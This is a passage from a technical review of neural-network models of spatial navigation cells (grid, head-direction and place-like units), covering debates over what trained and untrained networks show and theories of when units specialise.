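Much of the remaining disagreement is about words. Both groups accept that training a network to track position is not enough to produce hexagonal lattices. In the summary on the first page of their 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues call non-negative activity and centre-surround outputs "essential". But the highlights on the same page mention only path integration and non-negative activity, and Schaeffer and colleagues quote that line as an example of what they object to.

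Grid-like units could be said to emerge if they appear among a network's hidden units when no training target has a lattice pattern. They meet this standard, because the targets are simulated place cells with a single field each. A stricter standard requires training on the task to produce grid-like units across a wide range of reasonable settings, and in the sweep it did not.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that the output code builds in the lattice, and they are partly right. The code supplies one dominant spatial frequency, which sets the spacing. The triangular arrangement comes largely from requiring activity to be nonnegative, a constraint modellers have independent reasons to include because neurons cannot fire at negative rates. The result is less surprising than the early papers suggested, but the trained networks did more than reproduce their targets.

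The stricter standard matters for inferring a brain circuit's function. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that different tasks can lead to the same tuning. The feedforward network, for example, has lattices without path integration. They also point out that one task can have many solutions, and thousands of networks do track position without lattices.

### What path integration contributes

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review 20 years of theories about grid cells and take a position between the two groups. They do not think sensitivity to settings is a decisive objection, since the brain might simply use the settings that work. They see a bigger problem in the centre-surround place cells, which nobody has observed. But they conclude that path integration explains something about grid cells that the output code cannot.

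In animals, the lattices of grid cells within a module are aligned. Models that only encode position produce two groups of hexagonal lattices, rotated by 30° relative to each other. Adding path integration aligns the two groups.

Updating position is much simpler when all the grid units in a module have the same lattice apart from a shift. If one unit is active and the animal moves 10 cm north, the next active unit is the one whose lattice lies 10 cm further north. This holds whichever corner of the lattice the animal started from, so the network can use one rule everywhere. If the lattices were rotated relative to one another, the correct next unit would depend on the corner, and the network would need a separate rule for each place. But alignment also makes the code less informative, because no unit in the module can distinguish positions one lattice period apart.

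*The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) offers some support for the idea that updating constrains the pattern. It describes a model trained to keep distances between activity patterns proportional to distances in space. Without path integration, the model needed extra penalties to produce hexagonal patterns. When the researchers added a recurrent network that integrated movement, hexagonal patterns appeared without them.

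### Getting several modules

Most models that path-integrate still develop only one module. Dorrell and Whittington attribute this to training objectives that keep rewarding a network for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. A module with a single spacing does this well, but a second module with a different spacing is needed to distinguish positions one lattice step apart. Along a line, for example, modules that repeat every 30 cm and every 42 cm return to the same combination only after 210 cm.

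In *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022), Dorrell, Latham and colleagues used an objective that stops rewarding extra separation. They minimised

$$\mathcal L=\iint \chi(x,x')\;e^{-\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\;dp(x)\,dp(x')$$

where *g*(*x*) is the population's activity at position *x*, χ sets how much each pair of positions matters, and σ here is the distance at which two activity patterns count as well separated. With σ = 1, increasing the distance between two patterns from 0.5 to 1 lowers the exponential from 0.88 to 0.61. Increasing it from 3 to 3.5 lowers it only from 0.011 to 0.002. The model therefore gains most by separating positions that it still confuses. In one run with 64 neurons, all of them fell into three modules.

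Dorrell and Whittington compared the two kinds of objective, with and without path integration, in models whose activity was non-negative and had a fixed total strength:

| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rewarding separation | place cells | one grid module |
| Stops rewarding it | place cells with several fields | several grid modules |

These results apply when neurons are scarce. When there were more neurons than positions to distinguish, every version produced ordinary place cells. Grid modules therefore need path integration, an objective that focuses on confusable positions, non-negative activity and a limit on the number of neurons.

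Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models that produce several aligned modules without having them built in. One is their own. The other came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, who had criticized the early networks. They trained a network that develops grid cells, combining path integration with objectives that separate positions, preserve local distances and limit the network's capacity. It does not use simulated place cells as targets.

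The journal *eLife* published Dorrell and Whittington's review article with its reviewers' public comments. One reviewer objected to adjusting a model's settings until grid cells appear while also using the model to infer what grid cells are for. Dorrell and Whittington replied that nearly every theory has settings to fit, and that sweeps show the range of settings in which a theory holds. The reviewers also thought the article overstated the experimental evidence linking grid cells to path integration, and the authors agreed to tone down the claim.

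Their reply is reasonable if the theory then makes new predictions with the same settings. It doesn't answer the objection if the lattice is the only observation the model reproduces, because the researcher has used the same observation to choose the settings and to test them. Alignment is better evidence for path integration because it appeared when the researchers added the task, without a separate adjustment.

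### Which units move the position estimate

Conjunctive grid cells, which are found in animals, are the position equivalent of shifters. Each fires at locations that form a lattice, but only when the animal faces a particular direction. In hand-built networks, separate populations of these cells push the activity in different directions, as shifters do on a ring.

Sorscher and colleagues looked for these populations in their trained network. They arranged the units on a sheet according to their lattices and measured the direction in which each unit's outgoing connections were skewed. A hand-built network with four populations would show four clusters of skews, but the trained network showed only one, centred on zero. Most units had little skew, and there was no gap between classes.

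The network as a whole still pushed its activity in the right direction. For a small velocity (*vₓ*, *v_y*), the change in input to unit *i* is approximately

$$\Delta_i=\sum_j J_{ij}\,s'_j\,(M_{jx}v_x+M_{jy}v_y)$$

where *J* contains the recurrent connections, *M* the velocity input weights, and *s′* measures how strongly each unit currently responds to extra input. Summed over all the units, this excited the leading edge of each activity bump and inhibited the trailing edge. The mechanism from the hand-built models was present, but only in the sum. A researcher who had searched for shifters one unit at a time would probably have missed it.

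Cueva and colleagues did not report a histogram of this kind for their heading network. The position result shows that a trained network can shift its activity correctly without distinct shifter classes, but heading networks may differ. Their single-peaked units are much easier to sort into classes, and the wiring plots of the one published network were fairly clear.

Dorrell and Whittington describe other networks, studied by Schøyen and colleagues and by Pettersen and colleagues, in which units with striped maps did most of the integration. These networks could track position without their grid-like units. Chu and colleagues explain this by treating position tracking as two one-dimensional problems. Each set of striped units works as a ring attractor that tracks movement along one direction, and the grid-like units combine the results. The grid-like units in these networks are a by-product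 of the coding objective.

### Grid-like units without simulated place cells

Training a network without place-cell targets avoids the arguments about them. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 2,048 units to predict an agent's next sensory input from its rotation, its speed and a noisy, partly hidden version of its current input. Each unit was purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, a restriction called Dale's law. The network developed both place-like and grid-like units, although its inputs and outputs never included position.

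The number of grid-like units depended heavily on the cut-off. In the main network, 58 units had a grid score above 0.3, but 542 scored above 0.1. Wang and colleagues used the 0.1 cut-off in a sweep of 1,000 combinations of noise, hidden input and memory decay. Grid-like patterns appeared mostly when the network was noisy and did not form when too much of the sensory input was hidden. Schaeffer and colleagues used a much stricter cut-off of 0.8 but required only one unit to pass it, so the two sweeps cannot be compared directly.

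The number of grid-like units also varied between seeds. Ten networks with the same settings averaged 30, with a standard deviation of 19.2. Place-like units were far more consistent, averaging 299.4 with a standard deviation of 4.9. The variation in grid-like units complicates one of the paper's main findings, that removing Dale's law cut their number from 58 to 3. Those counts are about 1.5 standard deviations above and 1.4 below the ten-seed average. Dale's law may well be important, but some of the drop could be due to chance, and checking this would require several seeds without Dale's law.

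### The same sweep for heading networks

The pattern-formation theory also applies to heading, where the waves are cos *n*θ and *n* is the number of peaks around the circle. The sine and cosine outputs that Cueva and colleagues used contain only *n* = 1, so the theory favours units with one broad peak at any preferred heading, regardless of how the network updates its estimate. In this sense, compass-like tuning is built into the output code, much as the lattice spacing is. The 11 multi-peaked units that Cai and colleagues found must come from something the theory leaves out, such as the recurrent dynamics.

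Training a network to imitate head direction cells does not avoid the problem. Sorscher and colleagues also trained a 512-unit heading network to reproduce the activity of 32 simulated head direction cells. Each simulated cell's activity was proportional to *e*^(2 cos *x*), where *x* is the angle from its preferred heading. The single-peaked wave still dominates this curve, since the two-peaked and three-peaked waves are only 43% and 13% as strong.

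A better test would separate the information the task requires from the shape of the targets. For example, the network could be trained to output the sine and cosine of 2θ at full strength and those of θ at a tenth of that strength. The small outputs would still distinguish opposite headings, so the network would have to track the full circle, but the two-peaked waves in the targets would have 100 times the power of the single-peaked ones. If most units then developed two peaks, the shape of the targets would explain the single-peaked compass units in earlier networks. If most units still had one peak, the task or the recurrent dynamics would be the better explanation.

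The theory makes no such prediction about shifters, because it leaves out velocity. How many shifters there are and how distinct they are is more likely to depend on choices that affect updating, such as the turning speeds, the activation function and the activity penalty. Dale's law, which Cueva and colleagues did not impose, may matter too.

Such a sweep would be feasible. Five output codes, three activation functions, three activity penalties and three ranges of turning speed make 135 combinations. Ten seeds for each would require 1,350 networks of about 100 units, roughly an eighth of the number that Schaeffer and colleagues trained. Training each combination with several seeds is essential. Wang and colleagues used a different seed for every combination in their sweep, so a difference between any two neighbouring combinations could be due to either the settings or the seed.

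Researchers would also need to set the maximum heading error that counts as success before looking at any unit's tuning. The useful measurement is the full distribution of velocity slopes in each network. Checking only whether a network has at least one shifter would be nearly useless, because some joint tuning is unavoidable.

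## Untrained networks and removal tests

A network that tracks heading is bound to contain units tuned to heading. If networks that have learned nothing about space contain them too, finding "head direction units" in a network is weak evidence of what it has learned. Luo, Mok and Love (2024) argue in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* that this is so, and that neuroscientists should stop cataloguing such cell types in brains as well.

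### Heading tuning in image-recognition networks

Luo and colleagues moved a simulated agent around a square arena in a virtual laboratory, on a grid of 17 × 17 positions. At each position it took 24 pictures, 15° apart, for a total of 6,936 views. Three image-recognition networks processed these views one at a time: VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which apply the same small filters all over an image, and a vision transformer, which has no such built-in filters. Each network came in two versions, one trained to recognise objects in photographs and one with random weights. The networks received no information about movement and had no memory of earlier views.

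The researchers then labelled the units using criteria from earlier work on brains and artificial networks:

| Label | Measure |
|---|---|
| Place unit | has a patch of activity covering between 10 pixels of its activity map and half the arena |
| Head direction unit | length of the average arrow across the 24 directions, as in the heading measure described earlier |
| Border unit | scores above 0.5 when its activity near one wall is compared with its activity in the centre |

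Many units met these criteria at every depth of the networks, and networks with random weights also had such units. Most units had mixed tuning, often to both position and heading. The description of the heading measure includes no cut-off, which matters because almost any unit that responds to pictures will have an average vector longer than zero.

Luo and colleagues also trained linear decoders, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of the units' activities. After training on views from 30% of the positions, the decoders estimated position, heading and distance to the nearest wall at the other positions much better than chance. This was true for both trained and random networks, although the random VGG-16 gave larger errors than the trained one.

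"Chance" here meant guessing at random or always giving the same answer, such as the centre of the arena. Neither strategy uses the pictures, so beating chance shows only that the pictures contain spatial information. A decoder applied directly to the pixels would be a better baseline because it would show what the networks add. They probably add something, since deeper layers usually gave lower errors than early ones.

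### Why random weights are enough

A unit's activity in these networks depends only on the current picture. When the agent turns, the picture changes, and so does the unit's activity, unless its weights cancel every difference between the pictures. The unit's heading tuning curve, averaged over positions, therefore usually isn't flat, even if the weights are random.

The layout of the room can make this tuning look like that of a real head direction cell. Suppose a network unit responds to a window on the nearest wall. The arena is 2 length units wide, and the wall is 2.8 from its centre. If the agent moves sideways from the centre to the edge, the direction of the window changes by arctan(1/2.8), or about 20°. For a window on the farthest wall, 5.55 from the centre, the change is only about 10°. The network unit therefore prefers nearly the same heading throughout the arena and could count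 as a head direction unit, even though it only detects a window.

Random recurrent networks can also contain familiar cell types. *On the epistemic role of hippocampal cells* describes one that uses distance sensors to steer an agent around a figure-eight track, alternating left and right turns. Some of its units resembled place cells and head direction cells. Others resembled splitter cells, hippocampal neurons whose activity at a given place depends on the animal's route. But an agent on such a track faces roughly the same way each time it passes a given point, so a unit tuned to position will usually also seem tuned to heading. *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks* takes a similar approach to place cells, arguing that learned input connections can't easily explain many of their properties.

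### The reviewers' objections

*eLife* published Luo and colleagues' paper in August 2024 with three public reviews. The editors judged the findings important but the evidence for the main conclusion incomplete.

One reviewer suspected that the networks used distinctive visual features on the walls, as in the window example, and doubted that the results would hold in other rooms. The reviewer also pointed out that animals' heading cells keep working in darkness. An image-recognition network in the dark would receive the same black picture at every heading, so all its tuning curves would be flat.

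Another reviewer noted that the activity of the networks' head direction units depended heavily on position, whereas most real head direction cells fire almost the same way wherever the animal is. Real cells also behave as a connected system. When experimenters move a prominent landmark, the preferred headings of the whole population rotate together, even those of cells that fire when the animal faces away from the landmark. Independent feature detectors wouldn't do this, because those that respond to the opposite wall would still receive the same visual input.

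These objections convincingly defend the label "head direction cell" in animals, where it is based on much more than a tuning curve. But they don't show that a tuning curve is enough evidence on its own, because a researcher who applied only the published criteria to Luo and colleagues' random networks would find head direction units.

The third reviewer also objected to how the paper used its null model, which shows what one would expect to see if the brain had no special system for space. To argue that real cells are not specialised for space, researchers have to show that recordings look no better than the null model, for example in how many cells are tuned and how reliably. Luo and colleagues made no such comparison. The reviewer added that the case for place cells also includes experiments in which manipulating the cells changed behaviour.

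Luo and colleagues replied that critics had mistaken the networks for a model of the brain. They said they had meant to caution researchers to check whether a system with no spatial purpose also has a new cell type before giving that type a special role. They planned to blur the pictures to match rodents' eyesight, try other rooms, and test how the units' tuning changes between environments. In December 2025, *eLife* still listed *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* as not revised.

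The paper's cautionary tale is sound, but its abstract also says that intuitive notions of cell type "should be relegated to history". That stronger claim does require a comparison with recordings.

### Removing the best-tuned units

To test whether the labelled units were important, Luo and colleagues ranked units by how well they met each criterion, excluded the highest-ranked ones and trained new decoders on the rest. They repeated this with increasing shares of the units and compared the results with excluding the same number at random. The paper describes the effect on decoding error as minimal, even when a large proportion of the top units was excluded. Random exclusion had a similar effect. Excluding the units with the largest decoder weights had a larger effect, which grew with the number excluded, but the new decoders could still recover some spatial information.

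Removing a small fraction of the units in a large population should have only a small effect. Suppose every unit carries the same heading signal plus its own independent noise, and a decoder averages them. The decoder's error is proportional to 1/√*N* for *N* units, so removing 10% of them raises the error by only 5%, and removing half raises it by 41%. Units in a real network are more varied, but many still carry overlapping information.

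Luo and colleagues showed that the best-tuned units were no more useful than the others, but this doesn't mean that heading tuning is superfluous. In this experiment the agent faced every direction equally often at every position. Under these conditions, the activity of a unit with a flat heading tuning curve is uncorrelated with any function of heading, and a linear decoder given only such units can do no better than a constant guess. The decoders that still worked must therefore have relied on heading tuning in the remaining units.

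### Information that is readable but not used

Training a new decoder shows whether information is still readable from the remaining units, but not whether the network was using the units that were removed. For example, in a network of four units, A and C could both have activity 1 + cos θ, where θ is the heading, and B and D could both have activity 1 + sin θ. The network's outputs use only A and B, while C and D receive copies of the signals but send nothing on.

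| Units removed | New decoder trained on the rest | Network's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | correct | correct |
| A | correct, because it can use C | cosine lost |
| C | correct | correct |
| A and C | cosine lost | cosine lost |

All four units are equally well tuned to heading, but the network depends on A and doesn't use C. A test with a new decoder doesn't reveal this difference, because the decoder works just as well without A as without C and so requires neither.

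Larger networks can be far more redundant. If 88 units all have cosine tuning without noise, a new decoder can recover the heading exactly from any two whose preferred headings are neither the same nor opposite. But a network that sustains its activity bump through excitation between many units could not do without the other 86.

In Cueva and colleagues' heading network, the two tests would probably give different results for the compass units. The shifters' preferred headings also cover the whole circle, so a new decoder could read the heading from the shifters while the network ran normally. The compass units would therefore look superfluous by Luo and colleagues' method, yet cutting their connections destroyed the bump. Those lesions took effect mid-trial, with no retraining, so the other units could not learn to replace the compass units.

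One of the *eLife* reviewers made a related objection, that reading out a position is not the same as navigating. To show that tuned units have no special role in spatial cognition, researchers would need to remove them from a network that performs a navigation task and test whether it can still perform the task.

Even in a network that performs a task, information can be available for one purpose and not for another. In *From implicit learning to explicit representations*, Chaix-Eichel, Dagar and colleagues (2022) simulated a robot that had to alternate left and right turns on a figure-eight track. A recurrent network of 1,400 units steered the robot using eight distance sensors. The connections between the units were random, and training changed only the output weights.

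The network learned to alternate its turns. A separate classifier could predict the next turn from the units' activity with perfect accuracy, often long before the robot reached the junction. Two types of classifier given only the sensor readings scored 57% and 43%, close to chance. The network therefore carried a memory of its last turn, and its steering must have depended on that memory in some way.

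Yet the network could only alternate left and right turns. To make the robot follow other sequences, such as two left turns followed by two right turns, Chaix-Eichel and colleagues had to build a second network with extra inputs that signalled which way to go. Although an observer could decode "next turn: left" from the first network, this memory was part of a fixed routine rather than a stored decision that the network could retrieve or change.

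### Removing units from networks that track position

Luo and colleagues cite an earlier study by Nayebi and colleagues (2021) that removed units from networks trained on a spatial task. They wanted to know what the many entorhinal cortex neurons without a clear functional label contribute. In recordings of 620 neurons from 12 mice, these neurons' responses were as consistent across animals as those of grid cells, so the responses weren't just noise.

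Nayebi and colleagues trained networks of several designs to track position and used the units' activity to predict recordings of mouse neurons. In every design, trained networks predicted the neurons better than untrained ones. On a simpler measure, the spread of grid scores, the untrained networks were closer to the mice in most designs. Whether an untrained network looks like a brain therefore depends heavily on the measure. The predictions are not conclusive either, because Schaeffer and colleagues found evidence that networks with high-dimensional activity tend to do well on such tests.

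For the removal test, the researchers silenced either the labelled units or an equal number of unlabelled ones in the two networks that best predicted the recordings. Units with grid scores above 0.3 made up 21% to 24% of a layer, and those with border scores above 0.5 made up 16% to 20%. Performance fell by at most 1% to 4%. With stricter cut-offs, removing the labelled units did about as much damage as removing the unlabelled ones. With looser cut-offs, the grid-like units mattered slightly more in one network and slightly less in the other.

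This is better evidence about which units the network uses than Luo and colleagues' test, because it measures how well the network itself performs its task. It suggests that a clean grid or border pattern doesn't make a unit especially important. But removing a fifth of the units harms performance so little that a difference between types would be hard to detect. Silencing units until the networks fail would be a more sensitive comparison.

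Labelled units can matter more when few others carry the same information. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) describes a network that must track its own position and another agent's. Its place-like units carried almost no information about the other agent's position. A separate group of units encoded it, and some of them were tuned to the distance between the two agents. Removing these distance-tuned units impaired predictions of that distance much more than removing the same number of random units.

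The two results are compatible. In Nayebi and colleagues' networks, many units of different kinds seem to have contributed to tracking position, so the network could still track it after losing any one kind. In the two-agent network, fewer units could compensate for the missing ones.

### What the untrained heading network rules out

A label is stronger evidence of an ability when it is rarer in networks that lack that ability. Suppose a researcher thinks a network is equally likely to track heading or not, and tests one of its units at random. Suppose also that 60% of units in networks that track heading pass the tuning test. If 50% of units in networks that don't track heading also pass, a pass raises the probability that this network tracks heading from 50% to only 55%. If only 1% of those units pass, a pass raises the probability to 98%.

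Image-recognition networks are close to the first case, because every picture contains information about heading. Cueva and colleagues' network is closer to the second, because after the start of a trial it receives only angular velocity, which is the same for a given turn whichever way the agent faces.

The network can therefore stay tuned to heading only if it has kept some information about its starting heading, whereas an image-recognition network needs no memory for such tuning.

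Cueva and colleagues' untrained network lacked joint tuning, which fits this reasoning. Comparing it with the trained network shows that the tuning came from learning, which a tuning map of the trained network alone could not show. Luo and colleagues made the same comparison with their networks and got the opposite result, so the test can also show that a labeled cell type did not come from learning.

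The control would be stronger if the random network could sustain its activity. Chaix-Eichel and colleagues scaled up the random connections in their network, which helps activity persist, and then trained only the outputs. Doing the same for heading would show whether a random network with a longer memory can produce compass units or shifters. Cueva and colleagues suggest that a random network might store information in a form other than a ring.

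Shifters need a different control, because a network could remember a heading without updating it. Researchers could train a network to report its starting heading throughout the trial while it receives an angular velocity signal that it should ignore. The velocity input weights would have to stay fixed at random values, or training could reduce them to zero. Each unit would then combine a stored heading with a velocity signal, and its threshold could make it respond jointly to both. If many units in this network looked like shifters, shifter-like tuning would not be evidence that units in other networks update the heading.

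## When training gives single units single meanings

A label such as "compass unit" is most useful when each unit has a single meaning, but there is no reason to expect this in a purely linear network. Suppose a network keeps two values, *x* and *y*, in separate units. Another network could keep (*x* + *y*)/√2 in one unit and (*x* − *y*)/√2 in the other. With its connections adjusted to match, it would give the same outputs and have the same total squared connection strength. Since neither the task nor the size of the connections favours separate values over mixed ones, reading a network unit by unit works only if some other factor favours keeping the values separate.

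### The cost of mixing two variables

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, identified two conditions that can favour separate units for different variables: activity can't fall below zero, and training penalizes both activity and connection weights. The activity penalty is the average squared activity, similar to the one Cueva and colleagues used. The weight penalty stops the network from shrinking its activity to almost nothing and compensating with very large output weights.

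Because activity can't be negative, a unit that carries a variable with negative values needs an offset. If *x* ranges from −1 to 1, for example, the unit's activity has to be at least *x* + 1. A unit's average squared activity equals its variance plus the square of its average activity. When the variable averages zero, the average activity is simply the offset, so

$$\text{cost}=\text{variance}+\text{offset}^2$$

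Suppose every combination of *x* and *y* values from −1 to 1 is equally likely. Each variable then has a variance of 1/3. A unit that carries only *x* needs an offset of 1 to keep its activity from going negative, so its mean squared activity is 1/3 + 1 = 1.33, and the total for two such units is 2.67. A mixed unit that carries (*x* + *y*)/√2 also has a variance of 1/3, but its value falls to −√2 when *x* and *y* are both −1. It therefore needs an offset of √2, which makes its mean squared activity 1/3 + 2 = 2.33 and the total for two mixed units 4.67.

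Now suppose the variables fill only the diamond |*x*| + |*y*| ≤ 1, so they can't both be extreme at once. Separate and mixed units both have variance 1/6. A separate unit still needs an offset of 1, but a mixed unit needs only 1/√2 because *x* + *y* never falls below −1.

| Range of *x* and *y* | Units | Variance | Offset² | Cost of two units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | separate | 1/3 | 1 | 2.67 |
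| Square | mixed | 1/3 | 2 | 4.67 |
| Diamond | separate | 1/6 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Diamond | mixed | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1.33 |

The output weights have the same total squared strength in all four cases, so the activity cost decides which code is best.

Whittington and colleagues proved a general version for any number of independent variables that each have variance σ² and range from −*a* to *a*. If *M_jk* is the weight of variable *k* in unit *j*, and *C* is the total variance of all the units, the lowest possible activity cost is

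$$\Big(1+\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)C+a^2\sum_j\sum_{k\neq l}|M_{jk}||M_{jl}|$$

In the square example, the first term is 2.67 and the second, which comes from mixing, is 2. The second term is zero only if every unit carries at most one variable.

Whittington and colleagues trained linear networks with one hidden layer on data that mixed six independent variables. The hidden units specialised in single variables only when their activity was constrained to be non-negative and training penalised both activity and weights. Removing any one of these three constraints produced units that responded to more than one variable.

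### Range matters more than independence

Most variables that an animal or a network has to track are not independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when separate units are cheapest for any set of data. For two variables that average zero, with signs chosen so that each reaches at least as far above zero as below it, the condition is

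$$b^2+2w_1w_2\langle xy\rangle>w_1^2b_x^2+w_2^2b_y^2$$

for every pair of weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that are not both zero, apart from pairs that use only one variable. Here *b* is the offset needed by a unit that carries *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y*, while *bₓ* and *b_y* are the offsets needed for *x* and *y* alone. The term ⟨*xy*⟩ is the average of their product, which is zero if they are uncorrelated. If even one pair of weights breaks the condition, the cheapest code includes some mixed units.

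The offsets depend only on the most extreme values, so the corners of the range matter far more than the middle. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which deleting a single point switched the best code from separate to mixed. Two correlated variables should still get separate units if every combination of their extremes occurs. The same pattern appeared in networks with thresholds. In one test, a network had to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and the pixel's position within that region. Removing corner combinations from the training data made units mix the two variables much more than adding correlations that left the corners in place.

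Rare events can therefore have a large effect on the units, but only if training penalizes errors strongly. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network on four points at the corners of a square, one of which occurred 1% of the time. The units kept the variables separate when the penalty was strong, but when it was weaker, the network made errors on the rare point and its units mixed the variables. The rare fast turns in Cueva and colleagues' training could likewise affect the units more or less than their frequency suggests, depending on how much error the training allowed.

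Recurrent networks add another complication because their variables change together over time. Dorrell and colleagues analysed linear recurrent networks that had to produce two sine waves of different frequencies. If one frequency is a whole multiple of the other, the most efficient network mixes the waves. For example, cos *t* and cos 2*t* never reach −1 together, and their sum never falls below −1.125. A unit that carries the sum has a squared offset of 1.27, whereas the squared offsets of two separate units add up to 2. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come close to every combination of extremes, and separate units are more efficient.

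The theory may also explain why two experiments on grid cells seemed to conflict. Butler and colleagues (2019) found that rewards rotated the cells' lattices but left the cells purely spatial. Boccara and colleagues (2019) found that the lattices warped towards the rewards. Reward and position were correlated in both experiments, so a theory that requires independence can't explain the difference. But Butler and colleagues included periods with randomly placed rewards, which made every combination of reward and position possible, while Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward locations fixed during each day. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to report their position and their displacement from a reward, and varied the proportion of rooms with fixed rewards. Separate units encoded the two variables until every room had fixed rewards.

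Units can also appear mixed because the researcher left out a variable. In another simulation, a network tracked three objects with correlated positions, and each unit carried information about only one of them. A researcher who knew about only two of the objects would find units that seemed to respond to both, although these units tracked the third.

In a heading network, the missing variable could be the heading a moment earlier, because a compass unit that merely lags behind the current heading can seem sensitive to velocity.

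### Thresholds weaken the argument

These proofs assume that each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the variables plus an offset. Whittington and colleagues added this assumption to one of their theorems in a later correction, after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof. They also gave an example showing why the theorem fails without the assumption.

The example uses the same square of values but four units, each with a threshold at zero. One unit carries (*x* + *y*)/√2 when this quantity is positive, and another carries its absolute value when it is negative. The other two do the same for (*x* − *y*)/√2. No unit needs an offset, because one member of each pair is active when the other is silent. The total penalty is the average of *x*² + *y*², or 0.67. Without thresholds, the best code with output weights of the same total squared strength has a penalty of 1.33, even though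 each of its units carries a single variable.

In this example, however, separating the variables works as well as mixing them. Four threshold units that carry the positive and negative parts of *x* and *y* separately also have a cost of 0.67, with equally strong output weights. Whittington and colleagues proved that no non-negative code with those output weights can have a lower cost. Minimizing the cost therefore no longer guarantees that each unit will have a single meaning once units can divide a variable at zero.

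The evidence that single units take on single meanings in networks with thresholds therefore comes from experiments. Whittington and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of threshold units. When the correct outputs were weighted sums of the inputs, units in every layer specialised. When the researchers cubed the inputs but kept the same target outputs, units in the early layers responded to mixtures of variables and those in later layers specialised. The early layers had to undo the cubing before the variables were available as weighted sums.

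Another model was trained to predict its location, nearby objects and the best action. With thresholds, its units formed two populations. One had grid-like patterns that stayed the same when objects moved, and the other resembled object-vector cells, which fire at a particular distance and direction from an object. Without thresholds, all the units had similar, irregular patterns with several peaks. When the objects never moved, the grid-like patterns warped around them, as the theory predicts for variables that no longer vary separately.

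### Why heading networks need mixed units

In Cueva and colleagues' simulations, an agent could turn at any speed while facing in any direction, so heading and angular velocity had independent ranges. If a network only had to output these two variables, the theory would favour separate units for each. But a heading network has to multiply velocity by a heading-dependent quantity rather than output it, so some of its units must be tuned to both variables. Dorrell and colleagues accept this exception, describing neurons tuned to both position and velocity as genuinely mixed because they update the position estimate.

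The theory still applies if the product is treated as a separate variable. Suppose a network has to make both cos θ and ω cos θ available, where ω is angular velocity scaled to be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The cost is 2.67 for two units that carry cos θ and ω cos θ separately, and 4.67 for a pair of shifters, (1 + ω) cos θ/√2 and (1 − ω) cos θ/√2, exactly as for the square. The lower-cost code contains a compass unit and an unusual second unit whose heading curve is flat at rest, peaks at 0° during counterclockwise turns and peaks at 180° during clockwise turns.

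Cueva and colleagues reported no such class, possibly because of how units compute. Extra velocity input can't raise a threshold unit's activity at one heading and lower it at the opposite heading. A unit that receives heading and velocity signals directly can easily become a shifter, but it would need input from other jointly tuned units to develop the less demanding response. The theory includes the demands of holding variables, but not the difficulty of computing them.

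This also fits the results from deep networks, where mixed units appeared in the layers that had to transform the data. A recurrent network has no later layer to separate the results, because the same population computes and stores the heading at every step. Compass units and shifters could divide these jobs within one population, but the cost theory doesn't require them to.

The penalty also does not determine the compass units' preferred headings. If the agent faces every direction equally often, a unit with activity 1 + cos(θ − φ) incurs a penalty of 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 whatever its preferred heading φ. The penalty therefore does not favor headings along the sine and cosine axes, which is consistent with the roughly even spread that Cueva and colleagues found.

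### When the two costs favour different memories

In Dorrell and colleagues' theory, the relative size of the penalties on weights and activity doesn't affect whether it is best to represent variables in separate units. It does affect the best solution in the linear memory networks that Qian and Pehlevan analysed. Depending on the balance, the best network either holds a value in one persistent pattern, which keeps the weights small, or passes it along a chain of patterns, which keeps activity low.

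Between these extremes, the network has to choose the length of the chain. For a chain of *m* patterns and a delay of length *T*, Qian and Pehlevan estimate that the activity cost is roughly proportional to *T*/*m* and the weight cost to *m*³/*T*². If λ is the price of weights relative to activity, the total is roughly

$$\frac{T}{m}+\lambda\frac{m^3}{T^2}$$

and the best chain length is proportional to *T*^(3/4)/λ^(1/4). Making weights 16 times cheaper would therefore double the best length. The exact powers come from assuming a simple chain, but numerical optimisation also found that cheaper weights led to solutions with more patterns.

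Saving activity makes the memory less reliable. Qian and Pehlevan proved that

$$\text{activity cost}\times\text{sensitivity to noise}\ge T^2$$

where sensitivity is the amount of variance that noise in the units adds to the output. A network at this limit can halve its activity cost only by doubling the noise variance in its output.

Networks of tanh units that remembered one of two values showed a similar trade-off. When training penalized weights strongly, each value had its own stable state. When the penalty was weak enough, the stable states disappeared and activity stayed low until the output was due. Networks without the stable states were also more sensitive to noise.

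Ordinary training tends to produce the persistent solution. Qian and Pehlevan showed that gradient descent from small initial weights reaches this solution in the linear task even without an explicit penalty on the weights. A trained network may therefore resemble a ring attractor partly because of how gradient descent works, and a brain under different constraints could use another solution.

In a model of the mouse motor cortex, networks trained with an intermediate balance of penalties best predicted activity held out of training. The network kept its memory when the signal to respond came late only if it had been trained with noise. With a weaker penalty on weights, perturbing patterns that accounted for little of the activity was more likely to reverse the network's choice.

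In the linear networks, patterns of activity carry meaning, rather than single units. Activity can be negative, and rotating all the patterns changes neither cost, so the network can store the same memory in single units or spread it across all of them.

### Functional groups and how they vary

In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network on many cognitive tasks and found clusters of units specialised for different functions. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, cite this as evidence that task demands can produce specialisation without a network-wide rule imposing it. Whittington and colleagues point out that the units in such multi-task networks can't have negative activity, which fits their theory. Units in these networks are specialised in groups that support particular tasks,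 and a single unit in a group need not represent a single variable.

Tomoda and colleagues imposed specialisation directly by penalising the information shared between chosen groups of units in a recurrent network trained to remember two separate on-off values. The groups' specialisation appeared in the correlations between units before it appeared in the connections, so a wiring plot made early in training could miss groups already visible in the units' activity. Because the penalty acted on chosen groups, the result does not show how often specialised groups arise without it.

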